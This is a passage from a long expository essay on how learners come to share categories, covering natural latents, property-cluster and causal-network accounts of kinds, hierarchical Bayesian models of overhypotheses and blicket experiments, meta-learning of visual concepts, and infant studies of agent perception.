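Our uncertainty about the type is 1 bit before any flips and averages about 0.000063 bits after we see one half of them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that if Bob's variable mediates exactly, the average uncertainty for someone who knows only that variable is at most twice 0.000063, or about 0.00013 bits. So even if Bob has never thought about types of coin and remembers only how many heads came up in the first half, we can almost always tell the type from his number. Because the limit is an average, Alice and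 Bob could still disagree about a rare sort of case.

The result is this sharp because the factory makes only two types of coin. "Mostly heads" is a much vaguer category when coins vary continuously. In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, Carol flips a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other, roughly 900 times as much as in the factory example, although she has ten times as many flips. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias near one half, because their batches often disagree.

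The choice of parts matters too. If X and Y were one flip each, a guess at the type from either one would be wrong 30% of the time, so the type would no longer be even roughly redundant. Similarly, you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a cat.

### Where a mechanism ends

A property cluster can give every learner the same category only if the world also settles which mechanism holds the cluster together. The philosopher Carl Craver doubts that it does. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), he argues that convention partly but unavoidably shapes three decisions: which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, the mechanism that keeps cats alike includes the mice they hunt if we want to explain why cats keep their claws, but not if we want to explain why kittens resemble their parents.

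A defender of this view can reply that our interests only select among mechanisms that exist anyway. Mice affect which cats survive whether or not anyone cares about claws. This would make the categories real, but two learners with different interests could still draw different boundaries, both based on real causes. Each could work out the other's category if it tracked enough of the same causes, though a learner with limited memory might not be able to.

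In Khalidi's alternative to Boyd's account, kinds are nodes in causal networks. An influenza infection causes fever, aches and certain antibodies, and no further mechanism has to keep these effects in balance. Adults do something similar when they give more weight to shared causes than to shared effects. In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Onishi and Serpico (2021) argue that replacing mechanisms with causal networks does not remove the influence of people's interests, because someone has to choose the network's variables. They also consider a version of the theory that leaves out why properties cluster, and find that it cannot explain some of the predictions scientists make.

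Some categories have no mechanism that holds their members' properties together. In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) report that Boyd's account is becoming the received view in the philosophy of science, but object that it neglects many kinds. Triggers seem to be an example. Nothing keeps their other properties together, so learning that something is a trigger tells us little else about it. The objection may apply mainly to the claim that every natural kind is a homeostatic cluster. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus argues that the version of the account popular among philosophers differs from Boyd's own.

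Boyd (1991) notes that realists had come to treat almost every kind except the most clearly arbitrary as natural in at least some respects, and Hacking challenged this enthusiasm. The more kinds the account counts as natural, the less reason there is to expect two learners to settle on the same few.

Species raise a further problem, because biologists often classify by ancestry. According to *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, most biologists and philosophers think that species are individuals, not kinds. On this view a species is a single historical thing, like a family, and a cat belongs to its species by descent. The paper defends the cluster account against several objections, including that natural kinds can't evolve. A defender can also count descent among the mechanisms that make cats alike.

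Ancestry and clusters of shared properties are both facts about the world, so either can supply a category. But they can produce different groups. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, though they look much more like lizards. A learner who wants to reconstruct evolution will group crocodiles differently from one who wants to avoid animals with sharp teeth, and both groupings reflect real causes.

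### Evidence that categories have already influenced

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob predict the same data. In practice, people's existing categories affect what they choose to record. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, describe several ways this happens in science. Researchers seldom look for differences within a category, and they measure the features that define it more carefully than others. Chemists didn't care which isotope of an element they used in a reaction before they widely recognised the importance of isotopes in the 1940s. Clinicians and researchers have used several depression scales interchangeably, although only 12% of the symptoms appear on all of them.

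Categories can also change the things they describe. Patients diagnosed with hysteria used to see the same doctors, receive the same treatments and learn from one another what hysteria was. They may have become more alike as a result, which would have made the category look more accurate than it was at first.

Dubova and Goldstone call it a vicious circle when evidence confirms the categories that helped to select it. This matters for comparing machines with people. For example, when a machine learns from medical records, doctors have already decided what to write down. If it ends up with the doctors' categories, that is only weak evidence that the diseases themselves would have led it to them.

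However, Dubova and Goldstone think that categories and evidence can also improve each other. The people who built the first thermometers had no true temperature scale to check them against. They compared scales and looked for stable reference points while the theory of heat was developing, and each effort helped correct the other. On one reading of the history of chemistry, the periodic table directed chemists to experiments that revealed isotopes and noble gases, and these discoveries then led them to revise the table.

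Independent learners can also expose a mistake. Early in the twentieth century, a group of French physicists kept reporting what they called N-rays even after someone had secretly removed the conditions that were supposed to produce them. Researchers in other countries could not replicate their results.

Corrections can be slow, though. Biologists had microscopes from the 1670s but did not discover mitochondria until 1857, because they had dismissed the evidence as smudges or damaged cells. Dubova and Goldstone add that we can usually tell only in hindsight whether categories were helping or hindering. So although the world may eventually correct every capable learner, two of them could have different categories for a century or more.

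### What the theorem leaves open

A natural latent need not be a cause. Suppose a clerk copies the title of each file onto an index card. The title is a natural latent between files and cards, because we can read it from either one and it accounts for everything they share. But no hidden cause produces both the file and the card. The theorem concerns probabilities, so predicting what an intervention would do requires further evidence.

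Latent variables in psychology, such as intelligence and the "Big Five" personality traits, are good at classifying and predicting. But Godman (2024), in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, notes that the research behind them largely compares different people, whereas psychologists commonly think of a psychological kind as something that belongs to a person. A variable that explains why some people score higher than others on several tests may not correspond to anything that works as a unit inside an individual person.

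The theorem also doesn't show that any particular human word names a natural latent. For example, a photograph and a voice recording each give a rough idea of someone's age, but neither shows whether the person turned 18 last week, so "minor" (a person under 18) is not redundant across the two. A machine could learn all the information that photographs and recordings share without having any variable that changes at 18.

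The machine could still find a category that people invented if it also had data on how people behave, such as school records, court decisions and what shopkeepers do. Many people apply the same age limit, so it shows up in many separate places, and any variable that accounts for the agreement between them must include the limit.

It is much harder to say which separate parts of the data would each reveal whether something counts as "harm" or "fairness", because people disagree about what the words cover. Anyone hoping to use natural latents to point a machine at human values would first have to show that such words name something redundant. The theorem guarantees only if they do that any learner with the same predictions and a mediating variable has the information needed to work out what they name.

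## The view that the learner's prior knowledge fixes the categories

A child who can pick out dogs after seeing three examples must be ignoring nearly all the other ways to sort the animals. On the view that prior knowledge fixes the categories, the child can do this because they already have expectations about what a category can be like.

The view would explain little if its defenders simply assumed that learners have the right expectations. Defenders in cognitive science argue that learners acquire most of these expectations from earlier experience, by the same kind of reasoning they use to learn particular facts.

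### Bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. We empty several and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones, and then we draw a single black marble from a new bag. We could normally infer little about a bag from one marble, but here we conclude that the rest are black too, because we have learned that each bag holds marbles of one colour. Goodman called this general expectation an overhypothesis. It doesn't specify which colour the next bag will hold, only that all its marbles will be the same colour.

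Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the example into a calculation. Their model describes the stack with two numbers. β is the share of black marbles in the whole stack, and α measures how mixed the individual bags are, so a small α means that each bag is nearly all one colour. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

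(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

Suppose that half the marbles in the stack are black, so β = 0.5, and we draw one black marble from a new bag. The probability that the next marble is black is 1.05/1.1 = 0.95 if α is 0.1, and 6/11 = 0.55 if α is 10. The same marble is therefore much stronger evidence about the bag when α is small. We learn α from the other bags. After 20 bags of a single colour each, the model predicted that about 99% of the new bag was black, whereas a version that could not learn from other bags predicted 75%.

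People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum used to test the model, participants imagined meeting one member of an island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

Infants can learn overhypotheses too. The psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for four made-up categories. Each category had two objects, which had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The infants then saw a new object with a new name and chose which of three others shared its name. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a replication, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Without training, even 19-month-olds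 don't usually favour shape in this test.

Infants can learn to rely on features other than shape. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, infants learned to extend nouns to new objects according to what the objects do. The final test used new objects, words and functions. If training can direct infants to either shape or function, their early preference for shape may partly reflect the objects that adults name for them.

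Prior knowledge can also stop infants from learning pairings that conflict with it. According to *Eleven-Month-Olds Link Sound Properties With Animal Categories*, infants who heard the sound of one animal extended it to others of the same kind. When the experimenters paired animals with the wrong sounds, the infants did not learn the pairings.

### From events to a causal schema

Kemp, Noah Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning to Learn Causal Models*, applied the same approach to causal powers. Their learner sees blocks go into a machine that may flash when someone presses a button. The data are counts of how often the machine did and did not flash with each block inside. From these counts the model infers a causal schema, which is a set of categories and the causal powers typical of each.

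The model starts from a rule for a single block. Something in the background may set off the machine even when it is empty, with probability b, and a block that works sets it off with probability s. The machine stays dark only if both fail, so the probability of a flash is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − s)

With b = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. Researchers call this a noisy-OR rule, because either cause can produce a flash on its own but neither always does. A block can also prevent flashes, in which case the probability is b(1 − s), or 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the same numbers.

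Each block therefore has its own small causal model, which specifies whether the block affects the machine, whether it causes or prevents flashes, and how strongly. Each category has a similar model of its typical member. Blocks in the same category can differ in strength. In one set of data, a block had worked on 4 presses out of 10 and another on 6. The model estimated their strengths at 0.49 and 0.56 but gave a 90% probability that they were in the same category.

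The model also needs a starting expectation about the categories. In the model, a new block joins an existing category with a probability proportional to the category's size, and it starts a new category with a small probability. If eight blocks form two categories of four, the ninth joins each of them with probability 4/8.5 = 0.47 and starts a third with probability 0.5/8.5 = 0.06. These probabilities favour a small number of categories without fixing the number in advance.

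Bayes' rule combines all this. It weighs each hypothesis by how probable it was beforehand and how probable it makes the data:

P(categories, category models, block models | events) ∝
P(events | block models) × P(block models | category models, categories) × P(category models | categories) × P(categories)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is high if the block models fit the counts, and the second is high if blocks in the same category have similar powers. The third favours plausible category models, such as those with strong causes and a weak background, and the last favours a few large categories over many small ones. Giving every block its own category could fit the counts well, but would make the last factor low. The learner infers the sorting and the powers together, so neither has to come first.

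### How one trial can be enough

A learner who knows the schema can learn a lot about a new block from one press. The table gives the probability that a new block works on its next press, assuming that there is no background cause, that all the blocks look alike and that the earlier ones fell into categories of equal size. It leaves out the small chance that the new block belongs to a new category.

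| Earlier blocks | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Half never work, half work 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Half work 10% of the time, half 90% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| All work 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| None seen, any strength equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 |

For instance, in the second row a success makes it 90% likely that the block is strong, so the next press works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner who had seen no earlier blocks would need four successes in a row to be that confident about the next press. In the first row, a success rules out the blocks that never work, so the learner can predict 0.5.

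Kemp and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Twenty-four adults from the MIT community saw identical-looking blocks in four conditions. In one, some blocks never worked and others worked about half the time. In another, some worked rarely and others nearly always. In the remaining two, all the blocks belonged to one category, which never worked in one condition and worked about 10% of the time in the other. Each participant then saw two new blocks pressed once each, one successfully and one not. Participants rated how likely it was that 100 further presses would give 0 to 20 flashes, 20 to 40, and so on.

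After one success, average ratings peaked where the model predicted in all four conditions. The same flash led people to expect about 50 flashes in 100 in one condition and many more or far fewer in others.

The ratings people gave a new block before it had gone into the machine matched the model less consistently. After seeing blocks that never worked and blocks that worked half the time, people expected a new block to be one kind or the other, as the model predicted. But when some blocks worked rarely and others nearly always, the model found two categories and people's ratings showed no sign of them. In a later experiment with more blocks in each category and 20 presses of each block instead of 10, people's ratings suggested two categories, though the peak for strong blocks was not statistically reliable. People can apparently learn such categories, but they need more evidence than the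 model does.

### Giving up a schema

A learner who relied too heavily on earlier blocks would never notice a new kind. In their second experiment, Kemp and colleagues gave 16 adults more evidence about each new block. Either all the earlier blocks had been inert or all had worked about 10% of the time. A new block then worked on every one of its seven presses except the second. After each press, participants predicted how many of 100 further presses would work.

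Their predictions rose in both conditions, but faster when the earlier blocks had all been inert. A simple associative account might predict the opposite, since the machine had flashed more often in the other condition. A rough calculation shows why the model predicts the faster rise. After six similar blocks, it assigns a probability of 0.5/6.5, or 1 in 13, to the next block belonging to a new category. Suppose that a block from a new category has a 50% chance of working on its first press. One success then raises the probability that the block belongs to a new category to about 29% if the old blocks worked 10% of the time, and to about 81% if they worked only 1% of the time.

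Two simpler models did worse. One estimates a block's power as the share of its own presses that worked. It ignores earlier blocks, so it makes the same predictions in all four conditions of the first experiment, and after one success it predicts that the block will always work. The other assumes each new block is just like an earlier one. It explains the first experiment fairly well but can't explain the second, where people decided the new block was unlike anything they had seen.

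### Categories defined by looks, causes or partners

The blocks in these experiments looked alike, but in another of the 2010 experiments they varied in five features, such as size and colour. Strong blocks tended to share one set of values and weak blocks another, but no single feature separated them perfectly. People who sort such objects by looks usually pick one feature and ignore the others. Seeing what the blocks did led some people to sort by overall resemblance instead. Of the 24 who had seen the effects, 8 did so, compared with none of the 24 who hadn't.

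Categories can also depend entirely on what objects do together. In one experiment, 16 adults saw two kinds of identical-looking blocks. A block never made a machine work alone or with a block of the same kind, but always did with a block of the other kind. Five of the 16 adults sorted all 18 blocks correctly. In a reversed version, where two blocks of different kinds stopped a machine that otherwise worked, 9 of 16 did. One participant called the two kinds "activators" and "partners". By the end of the experiment, most people could predict how a new block would behave with others after seeing it paired once with a familiar one.

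Preschoolers can make a similar inference. Kemp and colleagues describe a study by Laura Schulz and others in which red and blue blocks made a train sound when they touched, yellow and blue blocks made a siren sound, and red and yellow blocks made no sound. Some children then heard the train sound when a white block touched a red one, and they expected the white block to make the siren sound with a yellow block, as a blue block would. Other children heard the train sound when the white block touched a blue one, and did not expect the siren sound with a yellow block. After one pairing, the two groups had put the white block in different categories.

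The model may also help explain why children come to rely more on causes and less on looks as they get older. Kemp and colleagues simulated the task in which a child must choose between a block that looks like the blicket and one that works like it. At first the model chose the lookalike, because a few demonstrations give uncertain evidence of what a block can do. After it was given several other sets of objects whose categories followed causal powers, it chose the block that worked like the blicket. However, the simulation supplied the correct categories for those earlier sets. A child would have to learn some other way that causes are the better guide, perhaps from adults' naming.

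### Learning the general before the particular

A learner can generalise about bags before knowing much about any particular one. Suppose we draw two marbles from each of 32 bags and get 22 mixed pairs, 5 black pairs and 5 white ones. We know little about any one bag, but we can be fairly confident that most bags are mixed. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum also found that if we can draw only 64 marbles, the best way to learn that bags tend to be uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags. If we draw 32 from each of two bags, we learn a lot about those two but little about the rest. If we draw one from each of 64 bags, we learn nothing about whether colours vary within a bag.

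Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, asked whether a learner could acquire the idea of causation itself in this way. They wrote 11 possible laws about how variables depend on one another. Two of them describe interventions, which depend on nothing else in the system and affect at most one variable directly. Combinations of up to five laws gave 691 possible theories. The learner then observed 50 separate systems of four variables each and had to infer both the right theory and the structure of each system.

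In most runs, the learner found the correct theory after fewer than 30 observations per system, usually before it had worked out most of the systems. By about 60 observations per system, it was learning new structures as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this early learning of the general theory the "blessing of abstraction". The learner can use evidence from every system to find the theory, but only a system's own observations as evidence about that system. Spreading the same number of observations over more systems generally made the theory easier to learn, and with only five systems learning was very slow.

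In the simulation, general understanding appears before the particulars even though the theory is learned. This weakens a common argument for innate ideas, which holds that if a young infant shows some general understanding before knowing the relevant particulars, that understanding was there from birth.

However, the simulated learner needed a feature that marked which variables were interventions, and without one it learned extremely slowly. A feature that picked out only half of the interventions was enough. An infant's equivalent might be the feeling of having done something, or a sense of when another person is acting. Goodman and colleagues therefore propose a "minimal nativism", in which infants start with a general ability to frame and test theories and a few simple perceptual aids.

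The simulation shows that such learning is possible in principle, but not that infants learn this way. The correct theory was one of the 691 candidates and had generated the data, so the learner was bound to find it eventually. The program also checked every theory, which an infant could not do. Toddlers' failure to push a block to start a toy plane is consistent with the idea that a full grasp of intervention develops gradually, but also with other accounts of development.

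### When children learn better than adults

If prior knowledge shapes categories, it should sometimes cause errors, and people with more of it should then do worse. Suppose that block D does nothing on the blicket detector, but D and F together start it. Someone who assumes that one blicket is enough (a disjunctive rule) will conclude that F is a blicket and D is not. Someone who assumes that two blickets are needed together (a conjunctive rule) will conclude that both are.

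*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how well adults and four- and five-year-olds learn which kind of rule applies. The children were better at learning the unusual conjunctive rule from evidence. So the two groups could see the same events and disagree about which blocks belonged to the category, with the children closer to the truth.

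Lucas and colleagues report that a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns general expectations and particular facts together, can account for this. Suppose the events people see during training are 10 times as probable under a conjunctive rule as under a disjunctive one. An adult who initially gave the conjunctive rule a 5% probability should raise it to 34% and still prefer the disjunctive rule. A child who started at 30% should raise it to 81%. Both would be reasoning correctly. A member of the project suggests in The Conversation's *Believe your eyes* that children probably have weaker expectations than adults, or perhaps different ones.

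Another possible explanation is that younger minds may be more flexible and exploratory in themselves, though less efficient. Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas (2015) suggest this in *When Younger Learners Can Be Better*, along with the explanation that knowledge makes people less open to new ideas. They report that younger learners were also better at learning unusual causal principles in studies with other problems and age ranges. If the difference comes from how the brain matures, the results are weaker evidence about prior knowledge. Testing an adult who had never met a disjunctive cause would separate the two explanations, but no such adult exists.

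The pattern does not seem to be limited to one kind of upbringing. In a 2017 talk, *When children are better learners than adults are*, Gopnik said it also held for children in Peru and in Head Start programmes in Oakland, California, which serve low-income families.

### What the learner starts with

The 2010 model groups objects that have already been identified. Before it receives any data, it represents the blocks, the machine and the relevant events, which are a block being inside when someone presses the button and the machine flashing. It is also set up to test whether one event causes the other and to look for categories. It could sort the blocks in a photograph only after another process had identified them. Like the blicket experiments with children, the experiments with adults don't test variable discovery, because the participants could see at a glance what the objects and events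 were.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a level below the events, where the learner would start from raw sensations. Other researchers had already built Bayesian models that discover features or types of event from simpler input. Kemp and colleagues saw no obstacle in principle to combining such models with their own, but had not done so. The 2010 results also leave open how a learner with no idea of causal power would acquire one. The model is compatible with the idea being either innate or learned earlier.

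A related worry is that overhypotheses need constraints of their own, which need further constraints, and so on. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum reply that we can keep adding levels until the top one is simple enough to be plausibly innate. In the marble model, the top level is one number, the average value of α that the learner expects before seeing any bags, and changing it makes little difference to the general pattern of predictions. This works well for marbles, but the top level is less clear for a learner who has to find out that the world contains objects.

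### Learning to learn without a hierarchy

Neural networks can acquire similar biases without separate levels for particular facts and general expectations. Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith (2005) trained a small network, which learned to extend names for solid objects by shape and names for substances by material. This suggests that a learner could have the right expectations without representing them as overhypotheses.

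Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum replied that the two models explain different things. Their own model describes the problem a learner faces and the best solution to it, while the network describes a mechanism that might approximate that solution. They also argued that it is hard to tell which assumptions are responsible for a network's success, and that the network approach did not extend naturally to structured knowledge such as grammars and causal networks. Their objection about structure looks weaker now that large neural networks write computer programs, but it can still be hard to find out which assumptions a network has learned.

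*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the need to keep learning new tasks can itself produce human-like expectations. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. Here the system trained on 7,251 tasks. In each, it had to work out a hidden concept, such as "small animals" or "fabric items", from a sequence of 120 images, with feedback after each image. The system started from numerical descriptions of the images that existing neural networks had produced, and learned a new way to combine the numbers in them.

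The researchers then compared the new descriptions with human judgements not used in training. The largest set contained about 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three images. The new descriptions predicted these choices better than the original descriptions did for all four starting networks. They also better predicted how people learned hidden categories, such as kitchen-related objects, from feedback. In a similar task where people learned which objects earned rewards, the new descriptions were better predictors for only two of the four networks.

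Demircan and colleagues tested whether the gain came from learning to learn or just from exposure to so many concepts. They trained another system on the same tasks but gave it a separate, permanent output for each, so it never had to work out which task it was facing. Its descriptions matched human behaviour less well in 20 of 24 comparisons. In nearly all comparisons, tasks based on textures and object parts also gave less human-like results than tasks based on higher-level concepts.

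This study supports the idea that a learner's history of tasks shapes the categories it finds natural, and that the learner does not need an explicit hierarchy. But the tasks came from concepts inside CLIP, a neural network trained on images paired with human-written text. Some of the human-like structure may have come from that text, even though the system saw no human judgements of similarity. The tasks were also about the contents of images rather than causes, so the study doesn't show whether the same training would lead a machine to sort blocks by their causal powers.

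## The view that infants are born prepared to see agents

A learner that builds its expectations from experience still has to start from something, and on the third view human infants start with a category of agents, things that act for goals. They can then separate people, dogs and spiders from blocks and beanbags before they know much about any of them, and expect different behaviour from each group.

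The best-known defenders of this view are the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey. They argue that evolution has given infants a few basic systems of knowledge, including one for objects and one for agents. They think infants expect objects to move only when something touches them, but expect agents to start moving by themselves and take sensible routes to their goals. People are both objects and agents. *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2006) reports that five-month-olds expect a person to be solid, as a block is, even though they know that a person can start moving without being struck. On this account, the category of person grows out of the category of agent as the child learns what distinguishes people from other things with goals, so adults who disagree about who counts as a person would still have started with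 the same category of agent.

If the category of agent comes before most learning, it should be abstract enough to cover things that look nothing like a parent. Experimenters therefore test infants with boxes, blobs and circles as well as people. They usually repeat an event until the infant gets bored, then change something and time how long the infant looks. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

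### Self-started motion and goals

Self-started motion is the simplest cue to agency. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children* describes an experiment in which five-month-olds saw a box start moving by itself. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that these infants were not surprised when the box reversed direction, stayed still after a knock or remained in mid-air. Infants who had only seen a hand move the same box were surprised. The first group seems to have thought the box had a force of its own. This does not show that they thought it had a goal, and in many other experiments simple self-started motion was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal.

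In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward devised the standard test of whether infants notice other people's goals. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right. The experimenter then swaps the toys, and the person reaches either left, for the ball, or right, for the bear. If infants had remembered only the path of the arm, they should have looked longer at the reach to the right, because that path was new. But six- and nine-month-olds looked longer at the reach to the left, so they had apparently noticed which toy the person was reaching for.

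Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object touched the toy instead of a hand. Infants also ignore which toy a person touches if the person merely drops the back of a hand onto it. In a later review, Woodward concludes that neither repeated contact with a toy nor the way an action draws attention to it readily explains the results.

Infants see hands every day, so this test alone can't show that they have a general category of agents. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, ran a similar test with a box that moved by itself. Five-month-olds attributed goals to the box too, which we wouldn't expect if infants learn about goals from people and only gradually extend the idea.

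### Efficient movement

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) used animated shapes instead of people and solid objects. They showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. Then they removed the barrier, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Infants who had first watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such difference. A detour apparently surprises infants if they have reason to expect a direct route.

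Gergely and Csibra's interpretation of this challenges the view that infants begin with a category of agents. They propose that infants classify events by whether a movement is an efficient way to reach some end state, without first dividing the world into agents and objects. On their proposal, an infant could see a goal in the movement of anything. If they are right, a machine that copied infants would need a way to evaluate actions but would not need to be given a list of what can act.

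### Response to others, and faces

Adults often treat something as an agent because it responds to them. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether 12-month-olds do the same. The infants faced a brown, furry object about the size of a dog, with no distinct body parts. For some infants, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but at times unrelated to what they did. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants but not for others. Another group faced a friendly stranger instead.

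After a minute the object, or the stranger, turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. The experimenters counted how often each infant looked the same way and subtracted the number of looks the other way. An infant looking at random should score about zero.

| What the infant faced | Average score | Infants who mostly looked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| A person who responded | 1.62 | 10 of 15 |
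| An object with a face that responded | 1.54 | 10 of 13 |
| An object without a face that responded | 1.35 | 14 of 20 |
| An object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 | 8 of 13 |
| An object without a face that did not respond | −0.46 | 6 of 19 |

Either a face or a response was enough for infants to follow an object's turn, and having both made little difference. Infants followed the person no more than they followed the furry object that had a face and responded. They did not follow the object with neither, though it had the same fur, shape and turning movement as the others, so they were not simply following anything that turned. That object also beeped and turned with no visible cause, which is further evidence that self-started motion isn't enough. In an earlier experiment by Johnson, adults said that the object "wanted" something or was "looking around" in just the conditions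 where infants followed it.

Infants might instead have learned from people that it is useful to look where responsive things turn. Johnson and colleagues accept that a category of "things that respond" would fit their data, but think that attributing a mind explains why responsiveness would be a useful basis for generalising. Meltzoff and Brooks (2007) point out that if infants simply followed any agent that turned, they should do so whether its eyes were open or closed. At around their first birthday, infants follow an adult more often when the adult's eyes are open, so by then they also know something about what eyes are for.

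Beier and Carey (2013) describe a system that can detect agents in several redundant ways. Something may count as an agent because it looks like a person or an animal, or because of how it behaves. This could explain why no single cue is necessary, but it also makes the view harder to refute, because infants who fail to respond to one cue may still respond to others.

### An agent behind the wall

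Infants also infer agents they have not seen. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, gave 12-month-olds a beanbag to play with, then repeatedly threw it from out of sight over a low wall onto a stage. Once the infants were bored, or after 10 throws, 20 of them saw a human arm come onto the stage after the beanbag landed. They looked for 6.1 seconds on average when the arm came from the same side as the beanbag, and for 8.1 seconds when it came from the opposite side. Another 20 infants saw a toy train roll in instead of the arm, and they looked about equally long whichever side it came from (7.6 and 7.7 seconds).

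Sixteen more infants watched a furry puppet with legs and googly eyes jump across the stage by itself, then saw it fly over the wall. They did not look longer when the hand came from the wrong side. They looked slightly longer when it came from the correct side, but that difference could be due to chance. A puppet that can move itself does not need anyone to throw it. Ten-month-olds who saw the beanbag behaved like the 12-month-olds, whether or not they had handled it beforehand.

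The study did not show what made a hand a better candidate than a train. The reason could be that a hand is the right shape for grasping, or that infants see hands move things all day. In *Knowing Who Dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007), infants aged nine and a half months used the position of a hand or an unfamiliar puppet to predict how an object would move, but not the position of a toy train. Since they had no experience with the puppet, experience of hands can't be the whole explanation.

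Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey think their findings count against the idea that infants classify only events. The infants in their study distinguished between kinds of thing, expecting an outside cause for the beanbag's motion but not for the puppet's. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether infants thought the unseen thrower had a goal.

### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

The infants in these experiments had spent at least five months among people. The previous section described a simulated learner that acquired a general theory before most of the particulars, so an abstract category present at five months need not be innate. Newborns offer a better test. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that babies only a few days old are sensitive to self-started motion. Even they have had time to learn, though, and it would be unethical to raise a baby in the dark to rule out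 learning from visual experience.

Researchers can test chicks before they have seen anything, because chicks walk soon after hatching and can be kept in complete darkness until the test. These chicks prefer faces to scrambled versions of the same images, and they are drawn to shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* reports that they also approach a stuffed hen more than a scrambled one, and prefer the natural movement of a hen, or even a cat, to a hen rotating stiffly. *A spontaneous gravity prior* reports that newborn chicks prefer things that move upwards, which only animate things can do consistently.

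Not every cue to animacy attracts naïve chicks. Animals usually face the way they are moving, but Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, found no preference for objects that do this.

These experiments show that some animals are attracted to features of agents before they have seen an agent, but not that a chick has a category of things with goals. A chick might be drawn separately to faces, upward motion and changes of speed without any idea that these go together. Even so, such a bias would keep a young animal looking at its mother and other animals, from which it could learn the rest.

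### Learning from one's own actions

The rival account is that infants learn what goals are by pursuing their own and by watching the people around them. The best evidence comes from giving infants new abilities. Three-month-olds can't pick up toys reliably, so in 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave some of them Velcro mittens that stuck to toys when the infants swiped at them. In a test like Woodward's, these infants then looked longer when a person reached for a new toy, but infants who had not yet practiced with the mittens did not.

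Familiarity also affects what infants can predict. Applin and Kibbe (2019) describe an experiment in which six-month-olds looked ahead to the mouth when someone lifted a spoon, but not to the hair when someone lifted a comb. Johnson and colleagues mention that experimenters can condition some eight- and nine-month-olds to follow an adult's head turns when they don't do so spontaneously.

The comb result is weak evidence about the origin of the category, since even someone who fully understands goals has to learn what combs are for. The mittens result is stronger evidence, but the mittens may have helped infants notice which toy the person was reaching for, rather than teaching them that people have goals. Woo and colleagues tested infants on reaches the infants could not yet perform, and concluded that they can infer the goals of these reaches without first-hand experience. This result and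 the one with the self-moving box suggest that infants' own actions improve their ability to see goals but are not its only source.

Infants might instead learn to recognize agents through a more general process, without special preparation. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* proposes that infants use their long helpless period to learn broad patterns by predicting what they see and hear, much as a large neural network does in its first stage of training. Agents are a large part of that experience, so a category of agents could be among the first things infants learn. This proposal would have trouble explaining the results with chicks, though it might allow for inborn biases in what infants attend to.

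### Helpers and hinderers

Some researchers have claimed that infants also judge agents by how they treat one another. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up the hill, and a third pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

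*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation for infants' preference for the helper. The climber bounced at the top after the helper's push, and infants may have liked whichever character they saw with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with experiments that tested the bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that infants prefer the helper when the climber looks towards its goal.

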